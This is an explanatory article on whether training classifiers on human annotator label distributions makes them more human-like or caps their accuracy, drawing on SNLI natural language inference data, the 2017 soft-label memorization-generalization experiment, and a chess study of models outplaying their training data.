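# Does training on human label distributions make a model more human-like or cap it at the human level?

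## Human labels as training targets, and what "human level" can mean

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph with the animal it shows, or a film review as praise or complaint. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and people often disagree about the label. Researchers usually collect a few answers for each example, keep the most popular one and discard the rest. The alternative is to train the model to reproduce the whole spread of answers. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a growing literature in language processing that favours this alternative, arguing that reducing repeated judgements to one label can discard meaningful structure. The spread shows where people find an example ambiguous, which a single label hides. But it also contains people's mistakes, and some models already make fewer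 mistakes than the people who label for them.

### One sentence pair, two targets

Much of the research on this uses natural language inference, a task in which a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify whether the premise implies that the hypothesis is true (entailment), implies that it is false (contradiction), or implies neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 such pairs. The premises are mostly photo captions, and crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote the hypotheses without seeing the photos.

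One SNLI premise describes a laughing boy who "reaches for a teal balloon". The hypothesis is "The boy plays with the balloon." SNLI's gold label, the answer that the dataset treats as correct, is entailment. But the boy may only want to hold the balloon, or hand it to somebody. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2017), in *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*, report what happened when 1,000 crowd workers labelled the pair: a share of 0.659 chose entailment, 0.026 contradiction and 0.316 neutral. (Rounding brings the sum to 1.001.)

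These shares are the pair's annotator distribution. The plurality label is the class that the most annotators chose, here entailment. A hard label is a training target that names one class as correct, so for the balloon pair it is (1, 0, 0), in the order entailment, contradiction, neutral. A soft label gives each class a probability, here the share of annotators who chose it, so for the same pair it is (0.659, 0.026, 0.316). In another SNLI pair, three people inspect a bicycle's front tyre, and the hypothesis is that there are people near a bike. Its gold label is also entailment, so it has the same hard label as the balloon pair, even though a larger share of workers (0.861) chose entailment.

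A classifier's output has the same form as a soft label, one probability per class. Suppose a model gives the balloon pair 0.80 for entailment, 0.05 for contradiction and 0.15 for neutral. Training needs a single number for how far this output is from the target. That number is the loss, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to bring it down across the whole training set. The standard choice is cross-entropy. For a target $p$ and an output $q$ it is

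$$H(p,q) = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln q_c,$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. With the hard label every term but one vanishes, and the loss is $-\ln 0.80 = 0.223$. With the soft label all three terms count:

$$0.659 \times 0.223 + 0.026 \times 2.996 + 0.316 \times 1.897 = 0.824.$$

The direction in which each loss moves matters more than its size. If the model becomes more confident and outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the hard-label loss falls to 0.020, but the soft-label loss rises to 1.588. Nearly all of the soft-label loss comes from the neutral class, which almost a third of the workers chose and the model now gives one per cent. Training on the hard label therefore rewards the model for becoming more certain about the balloon, even when training on the soft label would penalise it for being more certain than the crowd.

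A model can be trained on the share of annotators who gave each answer, or on one annotator's answer at a time, drawn at random in proportion to those shares. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) proves that the two methods have the same objective in expectation, and that the random draws add variance to each update.

There is also a statistical argument for the soft target, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) make in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. Training ordinarily aims for a low expected loss on future examples, averaged over the labels those examples might carry. The plurality label is an optimal stand-in for that average only if every other class has probability zero. Where people confuse two classes, the paper argues, the share of people who chose each label gives a better estimate. This assumes that people's answers are a good guide to the probabilities,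 which is in doubt for some tasks.

### Measuring human-likeness

Human-likeness, as the word is used here, means how closely a model's output probabilities match the annotator distribution. Cross-entropy against the soft label already measures it, but with an awkward zero point, because even a perfect match leaves some loss. What remains is the entropy of the annotator distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which is zero when annotators are unanimous and, with three classes, reaches 1.10 when they split evenly. It comes to about 0.73 for the balloon pair and 0.48 for the bicycle pair. Subtracting it gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

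$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{c} p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c} = H(p,q) - H(p),$$

which is zero exactly when output and crowd agree. The first model output above, with its cross-entropy of 0.82, has a divergence of about 0.09.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, add a third measure, entropy correlation. For every test example, they compute the entropy of the annotator distribution and of the model's output, then correlate the two. A high value means that the model spreads its probability on the same examples that divide people, but not necessarily over the same classes. If a model swapped the balloon pair's shares, putting 0.659 on neutral and 0.316 on entailment, its entropy would match the crowd's exactly but its most likely label would be wrong, so the correlation is best read alongside the KL divergence.

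A model could score perfectly on all three measures and still be wrong whenever the crowd is wrong, because none of the measures depends on the correct answer.

### Three human levels

Accuracy is the share of examples on which the model's answer, usually its most probable class, equals a reference label. Comparing a model's accuracy with the human level requires deciding what the human level is. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) lay out the choices clearly in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. Their "average" annotator is one picked at random from the pool. Their aggregated label combines the whole pool's answers, for instance by a vote. Their oracle label is the true answer, which researchers often cannot observe. They complain that many benchmarks have conflated accuracy against the oracle with agreement with the aggregated label.

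A small invented example shows how the first two differ. Five annotators label five sentence pairs as entailment (E), contradiction (C) or neutral (N). Each annotator mislabels one pair, and no two mislabel the same one.

| Pair | Correct | Ann. 1 | Ann. 2 | Ann. 3 | Ann. 4 | Ann. 5 | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | N | E | E | E | E | E |
| 2 | N | N | C | N | N | N | N |
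| 3 | C | C | C | N | C | C | C |
| 4 | E | E | E | E | N | E | E |
| 5 | N | N | N | N | N | E | N |

Average-annotator accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator gives the correct answer, averaged over the examples. Here, 20 of the 25 answers are correct, so it is 80%. The plurality label is right on all five pairs, so its accuracy is 100%. A model that scored 90% on a longer run of such pairs would be more accurate than each of these annotators but less accurate than their plurality label.

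The vote does so well because the mistakes are individual errors, which differ from annotator to annotator, so the other four outvote each one. Suppose annotators 2, 3 and 4 also answered entailment on pair 5, as annotator 5 did. Average-annotator accuracy would drop to 17 out of 25, or 68%, and the plurality label would be wrong on that pair, leaving its accuracy at 80%. Recruiting more people who read the pair in the same way would not help. This is a shared error, a mistake that most annotators make on the same example. MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* notes that most people believe Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. If shared errors are common enough, the vote can do worse than the average annotator. If three of five people make the same mistake on every question, the average annotator scores 40% and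 the plurality label scores 0%.

The two kinds of error also affect the labels differently. On pair 1, the plurality label removes the slip, while the soft label still assigns a probability of 0.2 to the wrong class. On the altered pair 5, the plurality label is wrong, but the soft label assigns a probability of 0.2 to the right answer.

The third level is agreement with an independent reference, an answer that does not come from the annotators being evaluated. It is the only one of the three that can reveal when the crowd itself is wrong. SNLI has no such reference. For about a tenth of the corpus, Bowman and colleagues collected five labels per pair and made a class the gold label if at least three annotators chose it. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs, and about 2% had no gold label. Individual labels matched the gold label 89.0% of the time. This figure measures how often annotators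 agreed with a vote they took part in, not how accurate they were. The plurality label would score 100% against the gold label by construction, and a model that was right where most annotators were wrong would be marked wrong.

Where an independent reference exists, the average annotator can be surprisingly inaccurate. Xu and colleagues generated 100 images of scattered coloured shapes for each of two tasks and asked ten crowd workers which colour, or which shape, was the most frequent. The program that drew the images had recorded the correct counts. Average-annotator accuracy was 0.836 for colour and only 0.542 for shape. In a less artificial case, Peterson and colleagues collected about 51 judgements on each of 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset that already had category labels, and called the result CIFAR-10H. *CROWDLAB* (2022) built a deliberately hard subset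 of these judgements, starting with the 25 least accurate annotators. The average annotator in this subset scored 0.909 against the dataset's own labels, while an image classifier trained on true labels scored 0.948. A vote among the same annotators would usually be more accurate than the average annotator, and so a harder standard for the classifier to beat.

Published comparisons often don't state prominently which human level they use. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a suite of ten language-understanding tests. The best systems of the time had passed the "human baseline" on six of them. For most of the tests, that baseline came from a majority vote, but for one, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it was the average of individual scores, 80%. The table of results therefore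 mixed two human levels. It also compared people and machines on different sets of questions, because the humans had answered only a small sample of almost every test.

### Facts and opinions

The tasks discussed so far all had a correct answer, even if nobody had recorded it, but some labelling tasks have none. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, contrasts two crowds. In the first, hundreds of people at a livestock competition guessed the weight of an ox, and Francis Galton reported in 1907 that their mean guess was 1,197 pounds. The true weight, which anybody could check on a scale, was 1,198. In the second, annotators tagged 58,000 Reddit comments with emotions for a dataset called GoEmotions. Five of them read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and each gave a different set of tags. The dataset kept only tags that at least two people had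 chosen, which left approval, chosen by two of the five.

A language model trained on these consensus tags predicted them better than 87% of the annotators did. As Kucharski points out, the model had at best learned the researchers' rule for combining the answers. It would therefore be odd to conclude that it understands emotion better than 87% of people.

When the task is to judge offensiveness or taste, the model's target is the spread of human opinion. A good model is therefore human-like, and "above the human level" has no clear meaning, because the crowd as a whole cannot be wrong. A model may well predict the spread better than any one person could, but that doesn't make it better at judging what is offensive. Individual annotators can still misread a post or click the wrong button, and without a reference answer it is hard to tell these mistakes from sincere disagreement.

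Whether a task has a reference answer or only a range of opinions depends partly on what annotators are asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group said whether they personally felt that each post was hateful, and their average agreement was 73.9%. The second group applied detailed written guidelines and reached 93.7%. The third group had only a short definition of hate speech, and their agreement was no higher than the first group's, at 72.5%. A company that enforces a written policy can therefore have a reference label, the correct application of that policy, for posts on which a survey of its users would find only opinions.

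Natural language inference lies somewhere in between. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair in which one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if we assume both sentences describe the same event, and neutral if we don't. Either convention is defensible, and a similar choice determines whether reaching for a balloon counts as playing with it. Singh and colleagues hold that where annotators legitimately disagree, the annotator distribution is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of one. That seems right for politeness, one of the tasks they study, but less convincing for another, classifying the CIFAR-10H photographs. These are only 32 pixels square, and people disagree about them largely because they can't make out the object. Each photograph still has a correct label, such as cat or dog, so the human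 label distribution overstates the uncertainty for a model that extracts more from the pixels than people do.

Soft-label training might therefore make a model's judgement more human-like, so that its probabilities spread out where people disagree. On tasks with a correct answer, it might also cap the model's accuracy at a human level by teaching it errors it would otherwise avoid. Lalor and colleagues raised both possibilities in 2017. They expected soft labels to improve a model weaker than the average human, and warned that a stronger one might get worse. They thought this danger was small for their own method, soft label memorization-generalization (SLMG), which adds a small soft-labelled set to ordinary hard-label training. The question is whether such a cap exists and, if so, whether it lies at the accuracy of the average annotator or at that of the plurality label.

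## The 2017 argument and the experiment behind it

In a short section of their 2017 paper, Lalor, Wu and Yu assumed that a model performs worse than the average human, which they called "reasonable in many cases". They expected soft labels to "pull models towards average human behavior", which would improve such a model.

They warned that if a model already does better than the average worker, adjusting its parameters to match the crowd could make it worse, since those parameters may fit the data better than the human population does. They thought SLMG would limit the loss because the model also trains on a far larger hard-labelled set.

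The paper treats disagreement between annotators as a sign that the true label is ambiguous, not as noise. But the warning about strong models makes sense only if the crowd is sometimes wrong.

It is also unclear which human level this training would pull a model toward. In an earlier version of the work, Lalor, Wu and Yu predicted that a model fitted to the crowd would score near the 50th percentile of workers. But a model that reproduced the crowd's label shares exactly and answered with its most probable class would always give the plurality label, which is usually more accurate than the average worker's label.

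### 180 sentence pairs and about 1,000 workers

Lalor, Wu and Yu could not feasibly collect soft labels for all of SNLI, because getting 1,000 answers for each of its 550,152 training pairs would have meant paying for some 550 million judgements. They instead reused labels they had collected for their 2016 paper, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, where they had wanted a test that would place a language model on the same scale as people.

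For that test, they drew 180 pairs from the tenth of SNLI that already had five labels per pair. All five original annotators had agreed on 90 of the pairs, and four of the five had agreed on the other 90. Each half contained 30 pairs per class. They then paid 1,000 workers to label each half, which took each worker about 30 minutes. After removing workers who failed attention checks, they had 983 labels for each unanimous pair and 976 for each of the others. The 180 pairs amount to 0.03% of the SNLI training set.

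This selection left out the pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so the soft labels come from SNLI's clearer examples. Even so, on 28.3% of the 180 pairs, fewer than two-thirds of the new workers agreed on a class.

The shares also depend on who the workers were. In one pair that SNLI labels a contradiction, the premise describes soccer players grabbing each other as they go for the ball, and the hypothesis is that a group of football players are playing a game. All the workers were in the United States, where soccer and football are different sports, but Lalor and colleagues noted in 2016 that people elsewhere might well call the pair an entailment. A British crowd would have produced a different soft label.

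### Two schedules and two losses

SLMG adds these pairs to ordinary training in one of two ways. In the sequential schedule, SLMG-S, the network trains on the hard-labelled SNLI pairs for a number of epochs (passes through the data), then on the soft-labelled pairs alone. In the interspersed schedule, SLMG-I, training alternates between the two sets. If each epoch included one pass through each set, the network would train on about 3,000 hard-labelled pairs for every soft-labelled one.

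The hard-labelled pairs always use cross-entropy. For the soft-labelled pairs, Lalor, Wu and Yu tried both cross-entropy and squared error, which adds up the squared gaps between output and target:

$$S(p,q) = \sum_{c} (q_c - p_c)^2.$$

(Dividing by the number of classes gives the mean squared error, which has the same minimum.) Both losses are lowest when the output equals the crowd's shares, but they penalize overconfidence differently. For the balloon pair, the output (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) has a squared error of 0.048, and the more confident (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has one of 0.197. If the network outputs (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001), the squared error rises only to 0.217, while the cross-entropy nearly doubles, from 1.59 to 3.15. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the output for a class that some workers chose approaches zero, whereas squared error never exceeds 2.

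The comparisons included the same networks trained on SNLI alone, and a baseline with 180,000 extra hard-labelled pairs. If 1,000 workers each label 180 pairs, they give 180,000 answers, so this baseline adds roughly the same amount of human judgement, in the form of hard labels. This is a sensible control, because any gain from SLMG might otherwise come from having more labels.

### Gains of less than one percentage point

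Lalor, Wu and Yu tested three neural networks of increasing strength. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads each sentence word by word and compresses it into a list of numbers. The NSE (neural semantic encoder) adds a memory that it updates as it reads. ESIM (enhanced sequential inference model) compares the words of the two sentences directly. The table gives their accuracy on the SNLI test set, which has about 9,800 pairs excluding those without a gold label. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

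| Network | Hard labels only | Best SLMG result | Gain in points | Extra pairs correct | Standard error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 76.7% | 77.4% | 0.7 | about 69 | 0.43 points |
| NSE | 84.6% | 85.1% | 0.5 | about 49 | 0.36 points |
| ESIM | 87.7% | 87.9% | 0.2 | about 20 | 0.33 points |

The standard error, $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ for accuracy $a$ on $n$ pairs, is how much a score would typically change if the researchers had drawn a different test set. It slightly overstates the uncertainty in the gains here, because both versions of a network answered the same pairs and much of the chance variation cancels out. The uncertainty in a gain depends on how many pairs exactly one of the two versions gets right. If that is a tenth of the test set, the standard error of each gain is about 0.32 points. The LSTM's gain is then roughly two standard errors and the NSE's one and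 a half, while ESIM's is small enough to be easily explained by chance.

The gains are also differences between a baseline and the best of four SLMG configurations, which combine two schedules with two losses. Picking the best of four would produce some of the gain even if soft labels had no effect.

To test whether 1,000 answers per pair were necessary, Lalor, Wu and Yu also built soft labels from only 20 annotators and repeated the training ten times. Mean accuracy was 76.9%, only 0.2 points above the LSTM's baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If four equally good configurations vary by that much, the best of them will typically score about 0.3 points above their average by chance.

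Label distributions from 20 annotators are less precise than those from 1,000. With 20, the balloon pair's entailment share would typically differ from its long-run value by about 0.11, compared with 0.015 with 1,000. Accuracy is an insensitive measure of this difference because it depends only on the output's top class. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* argues more generally that the annotation budget should depend on the measure a model has to do well on.

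The LSTM result calls for caution for other reasons too. Bowman and colleagues trained their own LSTM on hard labels alone and reported 77.6% accuracy, higher than the best SLMG result for this kind of network, so the soft labels may have made up for a slightly weak baseline. They also noted that their LSTM's accuracy varied by up to 0.5 points between evaluations near the end of training.

An earlier version of the experiment shows how choosing the best run can make a method appear to beat the baseline. Lalor, Wu and Yu trained the NSE on SNLI, then on soft labels with squared error, then on SNLI again. They did this five times, each time leaving out a different group of soft-labelled pairs. The five networks scored 84.3%, 84.3%, 84.5%, 84.6% and 84.9%, against a baseline of 84.6%. The best run beat the baseline by 0.3 points, but the average of the five was slightly below it.

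Overall accuracy can also hide a large change in one class. The paper's confusion matrices, which count how often a network gives each answer for each correct label, show that the number of neutral pairs classified correctly fell from 2,446 to 2,120 in the squared-error run. SNLI's classes are almost equal in size, so accuracy on neutral pairs fell from about 75% to about 65%. That loss would lower overall accuracy by 3.3 points unless gains on entailment and contradiction offset it.

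SNLI's annotators agreed least on neutral pairs. Bowman and colleagues reported a Fleiss's kappa of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Soft labels for neutral pairs may therefore have given a lot of probability to the other classes, which would explain the drop, though nobody tested this. Anyone who needs a classifier to recognise neutral pairs would regard this run as a failure, whatever its total score.

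### Whether any network was better than the average annotator

The warning about strong models applies only if a network was already above the average human. The obvious comparison is with the 89.0% of individual SNLI labels that matched the gold label. All three baselines scored below that, ESIM by only 1.3 points, so on this evidence the experiment did not test the case the warning describes.

That figure overstates the annotators' performance, however, because it includes their own votes. A fairer measure compares each annotator with the other four. If a two-two tie among those four counts as half an agreement, a rough calculation from the published totals puts the average annotator between 85% and 87%. The NSE would then score just below the average annotator and ESIM slightly above.

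These annotators were also unusually good. After finding that some early workers were guessing at random, Bowman and colleagues restricted the extra labelling to about 30 people they trusted. The soft labels came from a much more open pool, whose workers needed only an approval rating above 97% on earlier tasks, a US address and correct answers to the attention checks. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.60 on the unanimous pairs and 0.43 on the others, compared with 0.70 across SNLI's own five-label pairs.

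A direct comparison with this second crowd already existed. The 2016 study used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability and the difficulty of each question together. For the questions it kept, the probability that person $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the person's ability, $b_i$ the question's difficulty and $a_i$ how sharply the question separates strong from weak workers. An ability of 0 is that of the average worker, and each unit is one standard deviation. On a question with difficulty −1 and slope 2, the average worker has an 88% chance of being right, while a worker one standard deviation below average has a 50% chance.

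Lalor and colleagues kept the 124 of the 180 pairs that fitted the theory well enough, and sorted them into five scales by class and by how much the original annotators had agreed. They then tested Bowman's LSTM on these pairs. It scored at the 94th and 96th percentiles of workers on the two contradiction scales and at the 66th and 67th on the two neutral ones. It was below average only on entailment, where it scored at the 45th percentile despite classifying 96.5% of the unanimous entailment pairs correctly, because those pairs were so easy that most workers also got nearly all of them right.

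By this measure, even the weakest kind of network in the 2017 experiment was better than the average worker on four of the five scales. Part of its lead probably came from practice with SNLI's conventions. For example, SNLI labels the premise "A person is shoveling snow" and the hypothesis "It rained today" as a contradiction, but a worker could reasonably answer neutral, since snow and rain can fall on the same day. A network trained on half a million pairs has had many chances to learn how SNLI treats such cases, while each worker saw only 90 pairs. The new workers' agreement fell furthest below that of SNLI's original annotators on contradiction, where the network's lead was also greatest.

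If the LSTM outperformed the average worker, the warning implies that soft labels might have harmed it. Instead, its accuracy rose by 0.7 points. This is weak evidence against the warning, because the gain is uncertain and whether the LSTM outperformed the average worker depends heavily on the choice of crowd.

The earlier version of the experiment came closer to a proper test because it measured percentiles before and after training on soft labels. Lalor, Wu and Yu held out one scale at a time and trained the NSE on the other four. On the unanimous contradiction pairs, the network began at about the 60th percentile. They expected squared-error training to lower it towards the 50th, but it rose to about the 70th. They called this surprising and suggested that training the network to match the crowd's answers had led to parameters that happened to be better than the crowd.

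On the harder pairs, those with four votes out of five, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.80 on one held-out scale and from 0.89 to 0.71 on the other. Lalor, Wu and Yu had expected little improvement there because most of the soft-labelled pairs left for training were easier than the test pairs. Accuracy would also drop if the soft labels pulled a strong network down towards the crowd's accuracy. With 20 to 30 pairs per scale, the larger fall amounts to only four or five answers, too few to tell which explanation is right.

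### The protective effect of the hard-labelled set

There is even less evidence for the claim that a large hard-labelled set limits the damage. Testing this claim would require training a strong model on soft labels with and without the hard-labelled set, to see whether it lost accuracy only without the set. Both SLMG schedules use the set, so the experiment doesn't include this comparison. The small changes in accuracy could mean that the hard labels protected the networks, but they could equally mean that 180 soft labels are too few to do much harm, or that these soft labels weren't harmful.

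In the earlier version, Lalor, Wu and Yu varied the size of the hard-labelled set from 100 pairs to the full 550,000. After squared-error training on soft labels, accuracy stayed close to its previous level even when the hard-labelled set was very small. But a network trained on 100 pairs performs poorly and has no advantage over the crowd to lose, so this result doesn't show that the large set is unnecessary. The strong networks were trained on many hard labels, so the experiment never combined a strong network with a small hard-labelled set.

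The argument also fits SLMG-I better than SLMG-S. Under SLMG-I, training on the hard labels can undo an unhelpful change soon after it happens. Under SLMG-S, the hard labels determine where the network starts the final stage, but they can't correct it during that stage, when it trains only on soft labels. The small size of the soft-labelled set is then less of a safeguard, because the network can train on the same 180 pairs many times.

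Another difficulty is that most of SNLI's hard training labels each come from a single annotator. Bowman and colleagues showed each worker a photo caption and asked for three new sentences, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The label was the class the worker was asked to write for. Only about 7% of the training pairs received four more labels and a majority vote. Among all the pairs that were put to a vote, including those in the development and test sets, the majority disagreed with the original label 6.8% of the time, and there was no majority in another 2.0%. If the other training pairs are similar, a majority vote would not confirm roughly one in eleven of their labels.

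For most of SNLI, the hard label is one person's answer rather than the plurality label. Training on these labels is therefore close to training on the random draws in *Same Target, Different Basins*, which share the soft label's objective. The labels are not quite random draws, because the worker who wrote each sentence wrote it to fit the intended class. But the 550,000 hard labels and the 180 soft ones both contain individual workers' mistakes, so it is doubtful that training on the larger set could keep a network performing far above the level of the people who labelled it.

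### SNLI accuracy since 2017

The premise that models are usually weaker than people no longer holds on this dataset. The best result the Stanford NLP Group lists in *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* is 93.1%, from 2021. HyperAI's leaderboard, *Natural Language Inference On Snli*, gives 94.7% for a model called UnitedSynT5. Both models agree with the gold labels more often than individual annotators did (89.0%).

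*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) estimated human performance at 94.1% on a different set of sentence pairs, which it described as substantially easier for people than SNLI. The strongest models now do about as well on SNLI as people did on that easier set.

SNLI's gold label is decided by a vote among annotators, so even a score of 94.7% cannot show that a model is more accurate than the plurality label. That score does put the model above the average annotator, where Lalor, Wu and Yu thought soft labels might do harm. The gains they reported came from networks that scored between 77% and 88%, so someone adding soft labels to a current SNLI model can't rely on getting the same benefit.

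## What a model fitted to the crowd ends up doing

Lalor, Wu and Yu's experiment could not show which level of human performance a model approaches when trained on soft labels. The mathematics of the loss makes the result clear for an ideal model, one with unlimited data and the capacity to output any probabilities for any example. Such a model reproduces the annotator distribution, so its accuracy depends on the decision rule used to turn those probabilities into an answer.

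### The end point of training

The soft-label loss is the KL divergence plus the entropy $H(p)$, which depends only on the annotators, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence. Because $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$,

$$-D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c} \;\le\; \sum_c p_c\left(\frac{q_c}{p_c} - 1\right) = \sum_c q_c - 1 \;\le\; 0,$$

where the sums run over the classes that at least one annotator chose. The divergence therefore cannot be negative, and it reaches zero only when $q_c = p_c$ for every class.

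A neural network first computes a score $z_c$ for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities, $q_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Substituting this into the cross-entropy gives the loss in terms of the scores, and differentiating gives the gradient that training follows:

$$H(p,q) = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k} - \sum_c p_c z_c, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c} = q_c - p_c.$$

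Each training step lowers a class's score if the model gives that class more probability than the annotators did, and raises the score if the model gives it less. For the balloon pair, a model that outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a gradient of (0.321, −0.016, −0.306), so the next step lowers the entailment score and raises the neutral one. The soft-label gradient has no term for the correct answer, so it moves the model towards the crowd's distribution just as strongly when the crowd is wrong.

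Training on labels drawn at random from the same shares leads to the same end point as training on the soft label. For the balloon pair, the gradient on the entailment score is −0.02 if the draw is entailment and 0.98 if it is either other class. Entailment is drawn about two-thirds of the time, so the gradient averages about 0.32, the same as with the soft label. *Same Target, Different Basins* proves that the expected gradient is always $q - p$. The draws add a total variance of $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which is also the chance that two randomly chosen annotators disagree. It is about 0.47 for the balloon pair and zero for a unanimous pair.

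A model trained on hard labels is therefore still fitted to the crowd when each label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, as is nearly the case for most labels in SNLI.

### From probabilities to answers

A hypothetical task has a correct answer for every item. On 70% of the items, 95% of annotators are right. On another 20%, 60% are right. On the last 10%, only 30% are right, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group of items contributes when a model's output matches the annotator distribution.

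| Share of items | Annotators who are right | Points from a random draw | Points from the top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 66.5 | 70 |
| 20% | 60% | 12 | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 0 |
| All items | | 81.5 | 90 |

A model with perfect human-likeness can differ in accuracy depending on how it picks its answers. If it draws them at random from its probabilities, it behaves like a randomly chosen annotator and scores 81.5%, the average annotator's accuracy. If it always picks its most probable class, it scores 90%, the accuracy of the plurality label.

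The model's final accuracy does not depend on its starting accuracy. A model that answers with its top class and scores 85% before this training would rise to 90%, and one that scores 95% would fall to 90%. Both of Lalor, Wu and Yu's predictions hold here, but the level that separates them is the plurality label's accuracy, not the average worker's.

Total accuracy can rise even when the model starts getting some items wrong that it used to get right. Suppose the 85% model had been right on every item in the last group and wrong on 15 points' worth of the others. Training would then gain those 15 points and lose 10. On items where most annotators are right, matching the crowd only makes a good model less confident. Its probability for the correct class might fall from 0.99 to 0.60, but it would still give the correct answer. An ideal model that answers with its most probable class loses accuracy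 only where annotators share an error.

Training on plurality labels would also end at 90% accuracy, because wherever the soft label's top class is wrong, the plurality label is the same wrong class. Soft labels therefore do not lower the cap for top-class answers, but they do change the model's confidence. On the shared errors, a model fitted to soft labels gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, compared with 1 for a model fitted to plurality labels. Over all items, the soft-label model's top probability averages 85.5%, so it is slightly underconfident, given that it is right 90% of the time.

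Many systems, including language models, use a rule between the two. They sample at a temperature τ, which usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ, rescaling the results to sum to 1, and drawing at random. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one near 0 almost always gives the top class. If each item in the example has only two possible answers, accuracy rises from 81.5% at a temperature of 1 to 85.2% at 0.5 and 89.7% at 0.1. Over the same range, accuracy on the shared errors falls from 30% to about 16% and then to almost zero.

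### When the vote beats the best voter

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) uses this effect to explain how a model can outperform everyone it imitates. Its standard is stricter than beating the average annotator. A model "transcends" only if its average reward exceeds that of the best of the $k$ experts who labelled its data. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the model must be more accurate than the best annotator. In the paper's idealised setting, an expert chosen uniformly at random labels each input, and the learner has unlimited data and can represent any function.

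Proposition 1 covers a model that answers by a random draw. Its output $\hat f$ equals the average of the experts' distributions $f_i$, so its reward $R$ is the average of their rewards:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so this model can never beat the best expert.

Proposition 2 shows that sampling at every temperature below some threshold outscores the best expert if and only if always choosing the top class does. (The paper's temperature formula exponentiates the probabilities instead of raising them to a power, but both versions approach the top class as τ approaches 0, which is enough for the proof.) For a model fitted to the crowd, the top class is the plurality label, which may not beat the best annotator. In the example above, an annotator who scored 92% alone would beat the plurality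 label.

The other two propositions describe cases where the vote wins. In Proposition 3, a single expert knows every answer but, with probability ρ, picks at random from all possible answers. With ten possible answers and ρ = 0.8, the expert gives the correct answer 28% of the time and each wrong one 8% of the time. A model that learns these shares and gives the most likely answer is always right. In Proposition 4, each expert is always right in one area and guesses at random elsewhere. With five experts and ten possible answers, their average distribution is again 28% for the correct answer and 8% for each wrong one.

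Both results depend on the wrong answers being evenly spread. In the five-expert case, the four who don't know the answer might lean towards one mistake while still guessing correctly 10% of the time. If they choose that mistake more than 35% of the time, it wins the vote, even though one of the five always knows the correct answer. Experts with different specialities may still share mistakes in this way.

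### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. On the widely used Elo scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to about a 75% chance of winning. The experiment used Glicko-2, a rating system derived from Elo. The researchers drew on about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023 to train networks, called ChessFormers, to continue the written record of a game. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others on games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500, respectively. They did not give the networks the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board.

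To rate each network, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, although the first network's rating is nearer 1450 elsewhere in the paper. Either figure is far above the rating of the best player in that network's training data. The networks surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as Propositions 1 and 2 predict.

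Most of the improvement came from relatively few positions. In 100 games by the weakest-trained network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to 40.0%, and the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The explanation in *Transcendence* is that weak players may play reasonably until they make a serious mistake. If they make different mistakes, the most popular move in a critical position can still be good.

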